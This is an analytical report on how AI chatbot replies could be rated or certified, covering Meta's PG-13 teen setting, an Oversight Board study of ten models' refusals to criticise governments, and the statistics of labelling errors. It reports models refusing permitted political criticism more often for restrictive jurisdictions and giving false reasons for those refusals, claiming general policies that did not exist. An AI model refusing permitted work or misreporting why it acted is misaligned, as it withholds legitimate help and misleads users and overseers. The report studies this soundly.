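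The association was right that Meta had not followed the film board's procedure. But under the association's own rules, a PG-13 rating is a forecast of what most American parents would think, and a company can make that forecast without a panel of viewers. It could use software and then ask parents whether they agreed, which is roughly what Meta did for posts. The association's argument therefore shows that Meta's label was not a film rating, but not that teenagers see worse things on Instagram than in a cinema.

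The association had a better case about what parents would infer from the label. A parent who reads "PG-13" may reasonably assume that someone outside the company has checked the content. In standards bodies' terms, Meta had issued a declaration about its own product, but it used a label that parents associate with certification. Nicole Coates, a mother in Idaho, told Jacobs and Holtermann that the familiar vocabulary "makes us feel more comfortable — whether we should be or not". The Ipsos survey can't settle what parents infer, because it measured whether they expected to understand the setting. A better survey would show parents some posts and AI replies, ask which ones the setting allows, and count how often they are right.

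Outside commentators disagreed about how much Meta had borrowed from film ratings. Public Knowledge accused Instagram of "rating its own homework" and said it lacked the film board's outside raters, stated reasons and appeals. This account was rather generous to the film board, since it said film-makers frequently contest ratings, although appeals are rare, and didn't mention that film companies pay for the board. Even so, a distributor who gets an R receives a reason and can appeal, whereas Public Knowledge found no way to appeal for someone whose post Instagram's filter hid from teenagers.

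Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* took the opposite view and called the dispute silly. It argued that film ratings are notoriously inconsistent, and that nobody believed a panel of Hollywood parents was reviewing influencers' videos. Its more serious objection was that one company shouldn't set a single threshold for teenagers in Kansas, Berlin and Lagos, and it argued for defaults that parents could change. Meta's setting partly allows this, since a parent can let a teenager opt out or choose a stricter setting called Limited Content. Meta said Limited Content would also restrict conversations with AI from 2026.

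In December 2025 Meta changed its description of Instagram's teen settings from "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association met with a mediator in February and announced an agreement on 31 March 2026. According to the association, Meta must substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and carry a disclaimer that the association does not rate Instagram content or endorse the settings. Meta said its policies were not changing. In April it extended the setting to more countries (Meta, *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings*, 2026). The agreement's published terms do not require anyone outside Meta to check what its AI tells teenagers.

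### The Oversight Board tests ten models

Outsiders can check the replies of most commercial models without the developer's permission, because anyone can pay for access and send prompts. In March 2026 the Oversight Board did this with ten models from six companies, in its first research outside social media moderation. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July, examines whether models are less likely to criticise governments that punish criticism.

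The Board chose five restrictive jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). It compared them with five permissive ones that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It then sent seven requests about each target to every model, five times each. Two requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the target, and two were for material that justified or satirised violence. Excluding technical failures, the Board collected 13,524 replies.

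| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant, and some models showed no such difference. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% for permissive jurisdictions and 24% for restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive jurisdictions but 30% for restrictive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. (A table elsewhere in the study contradicts some of these figures, apparently because several rows carry the wrong model's name.)

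The differences are clearest in the requests for flyers about named leaders. The table shows how many flyers three of the models wrote in five attempts.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III (Britain) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
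| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to criticise Erdogan, it replied that it couldn't make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro claimed a similar general policy when it refused to criticise Xi. The Board found no sign that these rules existed, and it warns that models do not reliably explain their own behaviour. The reasons in the Board's own rulings let a user predict its next decision, whereas a user who believed Claude's reason would have wrongly expected it to refuse a flyer about King Charles.

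### What the refusal rates show

The Board's labels were unusually reliable. The Board counted a reply as a refusal if the model avoided the task, for example by writing a limerick with nothing critical in it. A version of CoPE, the small model that applies whatever policy it is given, labelled all the replies. Staff checked its labels on 390 replies that two people had also labelled independently. The two people's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.964, and CoPE matched their final labels 97% of the time. About half of these replies were refusals, so the high figures aren't a result of one label being rare.

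These reviewers agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists who scored mental-health replies, but their task was much easier. They had to decide whether a model had written the flyer, which they could mostly tell by looking, rather than whether the flyer might do harm.

The Board avoided that question by comparing how a model treats similar requests. A certifier could use the same design for other subjects, because it can expose a double standard without anyone agreeing on the right number of refusals. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer, and GPT-5.2, which refused nearly a quarter of the requests for critical material, both treated the two groups of governments alike. A model that refused everything would also treat them alike. To criticise a consistent model, the Board has to add a judgment of its own, in this case that human-rights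 law strongly protects political criticism.

The Board describes the refusals as possible "censorship by proxy", since it sent its requests from Australia, where Thai and Chinese speech laws don't apply. But the prompts it published didn't include the user's location, and the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model that declined to write a flyer for a protest in Thailand may have been responding to the danger to anyone handing it out there. Several refusals mentioned that danger, though the Board's warning about stated reasons applies here too. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. Refusing might still be a mistake, because a Thai demonstrator can judge the risk for herself, but it would be a different mistake from applying Thai law to an Australian. The Board could test which explanation is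 right by requesting a flyer for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra.

Speech laws also don't predict the refusals very closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdogan, although Turkey is one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, higher than one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Perhaps the model treated anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

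When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, so they weren't simply siding with repressive governments. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in restrictive jurisdictions, but often cited the user's safety or legal risk. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick answered whether to support an authority in a restrictive jurisdiction, it said no and nearly always cited human rights.

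The Board qualifies most of its findings. It says it cannot identify the cause, which could be biased training data, later adjustments to the models, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. It used a small number of prompts, all in English. It tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that people use, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off. Its results may not hold for newer versions.

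Some independent evidence suggests that training data is partly responsible. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a separate study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but expected them to try.

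The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has influenced a reply. This resembles the statement of reasons that European law requires when a platform removes a post. A company can report a request it received or a policy it wrote, but it may not know why a model is cautious if the caution came from training data. Companies could start by publishing refusal rates for matched requests like the Board's.

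Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared the Oversight Board's study with a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July against AI companies that secretly build ideological distortions into factual answers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers the problem the Board found real but the FTC's premise speculative. The Associated Press sought comment from several of the companies whose models the Board tested and got no immediate reply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the Board has no formal way to influence these companies. Meta, which funds the Board and made one of the models, had no role in the research.

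### Proposals for an oversight board for AI

Members of the Board have also argued that AI companies need outside review of their own. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) call the companies' content policies "paper-thin". They say Meta's AI use policy is just over three pages long, compared with roughly 80 pages of rules for social media, and OpenAI's guidelines are little more than 1,000 words. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are much longer. Facebook's users can cite its published rules in an appeal, and Carozza and Nossel want chatbot users to have something similar. Users could object to a reply as false, defamatory, hateful or harmful and get an answer, and they could reach a person if the harm was severe.

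A complaint process is probably the easiest of the Board members' proposals to adopt. If a chatbot falsely tells customers that a roofer cheats them, the roofer needs a way to get the statement corrected, and the AI company needs to know about the error. Carozza and Nossel add that the American law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts probably won't protect a company from legal claims over what its own chatbot writes. If so, AI companies have a stronger financial reason to handle complaints than Facebook had in its early years.

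Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose a more ambitious body with three main features:

- **Independent members.** They should come from many countries, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The company should not be able to take back their funding.
- **Outside standards.** The body should judge the company by human-rights law or by commitments that the company can't change for convenience.
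- **Published reasons.** The public should be able to see each decision, how the body reached it and how the company responded.

Yoshino and Lemos use these features to criticise Anthropic, though they think it has done more than many of its competitors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of the company's directors. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. They also cite Suzanne Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights.

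These are fair questions to ask of any company that says it is accountable. But the trust and the Oversight Board do different jobs, and an AI company could have either without the other. A body that chooses directors, as the trust does, can influence how a company spends its money and which models it releases, while the Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a particular post, such as a cartoon.

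The Board's record gives some reason for caution about copying it. Yoshino and Lemos repeat the claim that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's recommendations, although published evidence confirms fewer than half of those. Both are members of the Board, which wants to work with AI companies, so they have an interest in presenting it as a success. They acknowledge that the Board is "far from perfect".

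It is also unclear what a binding decision about a chatbot would require. Meta can obey the Board by restoring a post. If a similar body ruled that Claude should have written the flyer about Xi, Anthropic could send the user a flyer, but the next user might still get a refusal. To fix that, Anthropic would have to change Claude's training or its written policy, and the Oversight Board can only recommend such changes to Meta. Yoshino and Lemos want a clear line between binding decisions and advice, but they don't specify which decisions about an AI model should be binding. A body with power only over single replies would change very little, even if it were independent and its decisions were well reasoned.

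A more useful arrangement might combine published reasons with the Board's method of testing. The body would rule on one reply, and the company would then have to report how often its model followed the ruling on a few hundred similar prompts. The Oversight Board's post about the study, *An Export We Don’t Want*, similarly calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Engadget reported that, as of July 2026, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

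### Rating a whole AI product

A ruling on one reply is not much help to parents choosing a chatbot for a child, because they want to know about the product before the child uses it. App stores already give chatbot apps age ratings, as they do games, based largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. A game's developer can look up whether the game contains blood or simulated gambling, while a chatbot's developer can describe what the chatbot is supposed to avoid but has to test it to find out how often it succeeds.

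Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films and television, also publishes risk ratings of AI products. A risk rating is harder to check than a film board's forecast of parents' opinions, because checking it requires at least agreement on which replies are dangerous.

Meta's survey and the Board's study suggest how to test an age rating for a chatbot. A rating body could collect several hundred questions that teenagers ask, send each one to the chatbot several times, and have parents judge the replies without knowing which product wrote them. It should publish both the share of replies that most parents found unsuitable and the share of reasonable questions that the chatbot refused. Without the second figure, a chatbot could earn an excellent rating by refusing reasonable questions, such as a 13-year-old girl's questions about periods. The rating would also need to name the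 version tested and expire when the developer replaced that version.

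## How judging an AI response differs from judging a film or a post

The American film board can certify a film because every copy shown in a cinema must match the one its raters watched. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and a tester may have seen neither.

### One reply out of many

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a reply. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew replies with different labels. Even with the temperature fixed at its highest setting, 13% to 24% did.

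Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied the most, while responses to the 15 requests about self-harm hardly varied. Some of the variation came from the labelling, since the two judge models Larsen used agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.62). Larger commercial models may also vary less.

A model's overall refusal rate seems to vary much less. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, found that random sampling made no significant difference to this rate. Both findings can be true because a worse reply than usual to one request can offset a better one to another. A certifier can therefore attest to a rate over many requests more confidently than to the answer to any single request.

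Rare failures on a single question are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in 20. A tester who asks it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only safe answers, and would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one.

A film board's certificate covers a fixed work, so it doesn't suit a chatbot, whose replies vary. The random samples that Meta uses to estimate prevalence and YouTube uses to check its advertising would suit one better, because both already measure content that changes every day. A certifier would have to draw a new sample for each version of the model. Game boards offer less help because they can rely on publishers to disclose a game's worst scene. A publisher can find that scene even though the game plays differently each time, since everything the publisher made is on the disc, but a chatbot's developer has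 no way to look up the worst reply.

### Refusals without an appeal

Facebook can restore a post it has removed, and the author has a reason to ask. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) says that authors deserve an explanation, should know whether a person or a machine decided, and should be able to add context the reviewer may have missed.

When a chatbot refuses a request, it usually gives a sentence of explanation, but the explanation may be false, as when Claude claimed it wouldn't make flyers criticising any political figure. If the chatbot leaves something out without saying so, the user may not notice. An outside reviewer would have no record of the case unless she saved the conversation and sent it in. Unlike Facebook's users, she can ask again and explain why she wants to know, which for many refusals is probably better than an appeal.

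Harmful replies are harder to discover than harmful posts. Strangers can see a post and report it, but the only witness to a private conversation may be the person it harms. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's AI safety team, adds that chatbot companies mostly lack the sharing patterns that helped platforms find bad posts. Yang and Crosier Samuel, who wrote up a Harvard class on content policy, place chatbots between Facebook, where people expect moderation, and Google Docs, where they don't. Users' expectation of privacy also limits how many real conversations a certifier could reasonably read.

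Public reporting and the duty to give reasons both carry over to chatbots, though a company can only give reasons it knows. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, asked whether AI companies should report how often they reject prompts, and why. Overturn rates are a poor measure of a platform's error rate, and would be an even worse measure of a chatbot's, because most people would rather rephrase a question than appeal.

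### A company judging its own product

Unlike Meta's reviewers, who judge what other people have written, an AI company judges text that its own model wrote. American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects such text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had become attached to. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The case settled in early 2026, which left the question open.

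The Oversight Board asks whether each removal was necessary because a platform that removes too much silences its users. That test applies less directly to an over-cautious chatbot, which can keep useful information from the person asking but doesn't silence anyone in that sense. A game ratings board looks like the closer precedent. Game publishers, like AI companies, make the content themselves and profit from it, and the American board can fine publishers for incomplete disclosures.

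AI companies also have a stronger conflict of interest than platforms do when they judge harm. Meta can blame a user for a vile post, but an AI company that labels its own chatbot's reply harmful is admitting a defect in its product. Independent labelling is therefore more important for chatbots than it was for posts.

Two companies often share responsibility for an AI product. Gahntz gives the example of Snapchat, which added its own precautions to the chatbot in its app. A certificate for the underlying model would not cover Snapchat's version, so the certifier would have to name the app as well as the model.

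### Answering in part

A film board that finds a film too strong for 12-year-olds can rate it 15 without changing the film. A model can change its answer instead. If a user asks about overdoses, it might describe the warning signs and leave out the doses. About 11% of one model's replies in Larsen's study were partial answers of this kind, with limited information and caveats. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't record whether the model left out the right part.

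Age categories carry over in a modified form. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says that ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts a suicide. Under-18s get a stricter version, which does not discuss suicide with them, according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT won't talk to teens about suicide any more*. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building software to predict users' ages, that anyone whose age it couldn't predict confidently would get the under-18 version, and that adults would be able to prove their age.

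A certifier would therefore have to test both versions and find out how often the software puts people in the wrong one. A cinema can check a customer's age by looking at a passport. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks how teenagers or their parents could contest the software's wrong guess.

### Whether the governance problem is the same

Some people who have worked on platform safety think these differences matter less than what the two fields share. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues that many AI safety problems closely resemble ones that platforms spent two decades learning to handle. She recommends bringing experts from other disciplines into safety teams, building safety in from the start, publishing test failures, preparing for harms nobody predicted and involving the people most likely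 to be harmed.

This is persuasive as advice about organisations. A company can hide bad test results whether a user or a model wrote the text, and people disagree about harm in both cases. The Harvard class discussed an Oversight Board case about a Facebook post quoting the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, and split almost evenly on whether it should stay up. The students would probably have split similarly if a chatbot had produced the same content on request.

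The argument is weaker on measurement. A certifier cannot learn from the history of platforms how many times to ask a chatbot the same question, or whether last month's result applies to this month's model. Vykhrest herself notes that social media amplified what users made, while advanced AI systems generate content, make decisions and act.

*Speed-Running Content Moderation* draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that "keep it up or take it down" was always the wrong question, and that chatbots force companies to ask what a reply should say. It favours checking whether a reply falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable. That is a sensible aim for training a model, but a certifier would still have to decide whether each reply was inside the range, which is another yes-or-no question. The range may also be very wide, given how far three psychiatrists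 differed over what a chatbot should tell a distressed user. (The essay's author now works for a company that evaluates AI with expert-written criteria.)

### One story, four procedures

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a short story about a student who harms herself. The reply describes the act realistically, names the object she uses and mentions the relief she feels. It gives no instructions, and the story ends before anyone finds out.

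A factual questionnaire, like the one game and app developers fill in, would record the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the reply depict self-harm? | Yes |
| Is it fiction? | Yes |
| Does it name the means? | Yes |
| Does it give instructions? | No |
| Does the character feel better afterwards? | Yes |
| Does anyone offer her help? | No |

Based on these answers, one rating body might rate the story "adults only, depicts self-harm", and a stricter one might not allow it at all. A certifier could attest that the answers are accurate and that the rating follows from them, but not that these were the right questions. Even the fourth answer takes some judgment, since a vivid enough description can teach a reader something without being a set of instructions.

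A panel vote would produce a forecast of how adults in general would judge a response. Suppose nine adults read the story separately, and six consider it acceptable for an adult who asked for it. A certifier could attest that most adults would probably agree, but even if the nine were a random sample, the share of all adults who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%. Asking 400 people would reduce the margin of error to about five points either way, but nobody can poll 400 people about every reply.

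Suppose two trained reviewers judge the story under a policy that allows fiction about self-harm but forbids replies that "present self-harm as a solution". One passes the story, and the other flags it because the student feels relief. A third reviewer breaks the tie by passing it. The certifier could then attest that the reply complied with the policy as two of the three reviewers interpreted it.

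How much a third reviewer's tiebreak adds depends on what other reviewers would have decided. If 60% of them would pass the story, a random group of three would pass it by majority 65% of the time, so the tiebreak adds almost nothing. If 95% would pass it, a group of three would do so 99% of the time. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement between two coders often reflects an ambiguous item or an unstable guideline rather than a careless coder. Here the ambiguous phrase is "as a solution", which could refer to advice for the user or to a character's feelings. A certifier should therefore report how often it needed the third reviewer.

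An appeal needs someone with a complaint, so suppose instead that the chatbot refused to write the story. The novelist explains that her book is for adults. The appeals panel rules that the phrase covers only advice to the user, and that the chatbot should have written the story, if necessary without naming the object. The panel could certify that the refusal broke the company's own policy, and its reasons would settle the point that divided the two reviewers, but it could not certify that the chatbot will write the story for the next novelist.

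None of these procedures would establish whether the story might lead a vulnerable reader to hurt herself. That would take research on readers, which a reviewer who looks only at the text can't provide.

### What labelling errors do to a measured rate

Most certificates for a chatbot would have to cover thousands of replies, and small labelling errors can then badly distort the result. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies truly violate its policy. The labellers catch 90% of the violations but also wrongly flag 5% of the other replies. Out of 10,000 replies:

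| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 100 | 90 |
| Not violating | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

The measured rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and 85% of the flagged replies are harmless. If a certificate required a measured rate below 5%, no chatbot could earn it with these labellers, because even a perfect one would score 5%. A chatbot that violated its policy twice as often would score 6.7%, so halving its violations would also lower the measured rate by only about an eighth.

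The false flags matter so much because violations are rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the remaining content makes about half of all flags false.

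If the certifier knows how often the labellers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the measured rate:

True rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0.85 / 85 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model does the labelling, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human checkers who make mistakes. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to use it once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example the false-flag rate is 85% of the measured rate.

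The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. To estimate the false-flag rate, a certifier has to give the labellers replies that experts have already judged harmless. With 400 such replies, an estimate of 5% could easily be off by two percentage points in either direction. Using a false-flag rate of 3% would give a corrected figure of 3.3%, while using 7% would give a figure below zero.

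Experts would have to label about 46,000 harmless replies to reduce this source of uncertainty in the corrected rate to roughly 0.2 points. They would do slightly better by labelling 10,000 random replies themselves and ignoring the ordinary labellers. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The correction did not beat using the same number of human labels directly for any of the seven models. It did on an easier task, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

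A judge's error rates can also change when the chatbot changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark two other models' answers to exam-style questions, and found that a judge could be much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates sometimes ranked the weaker model ahead with high confidence.

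The same thing could happen between two versions of one chatbot. Suppose a new version adds more polite warnings, so labellers wrongly flag only 3% of its harmless replies. Its true violation rate has doubled to 2%, but the measured rate falls from 5.85% to 4.74%. If the certifier corrects this with the old error rates, the result is slightly below zero, so the new version appears to have no violations.

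### When reviewers disagree about what a violation is

The correction assumes that every reply either is or isn't a violation, and that someone can find out which. Without those assumptions, no one can tell a correct flag from a false one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes either that people agree or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements.

If half of all experts consider the story about the student a violation, a labeller who flags it is right or wrong depending on which expert supplied the gold label. At Pinterest, experts who re-examined the labelling model's false flags typically found borderline material rather than innocent content. Dobi and colleagues count these flags as errors because their measure follows the written policy strictly. That is a reasonable way to apply the policy, but a different one would change the error rates.

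Suppose a chatbot's 10,000 replies include 50 clear violations, 200 borderline replies like the story, and 9,750 that everyone accepts. Labellers flag 45 of the clear violations, 100 of the borderline replies and 195 of the acceptable ones, which gives a measured violation rate of 3.4%. A strict expert counts every borderline reply as a violation, and a lenient one counts none.

| Gold labels from | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Corrected rate |
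|---|---|---|---|
| Strict expert | 58% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Lenient expert | 90% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The replies and the labellers' flags are identical in both rows, yet one corrected rate is five times the other. Both calculations are right. The formula adjusts for the labellers' departures from the gold labels, so its result depends on how those gold labels define a violation. Collecting more labels makes each rate more precise but does not bring the two closer together.

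High agreement among the labellers wouldn't help either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability statistics calculated without gold labels describe the test items and the checklist and can't show whether the judge is right.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether a set of labels looks as if each item has one true answer or each annotator has their own. A certifier could run such a test for each category of harm before using the correction. The test would probably point to one true answer per item for replies containing malware, but not for stories about self-harm.

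For the categories that fail, the certifier could still certify a violation rate if it named the panel and the policy that define a violation. The chatbot in the table could then truthfully be certified at either 0.5% or 2.5%, and a parent would need to know which panel the certificate relied on.
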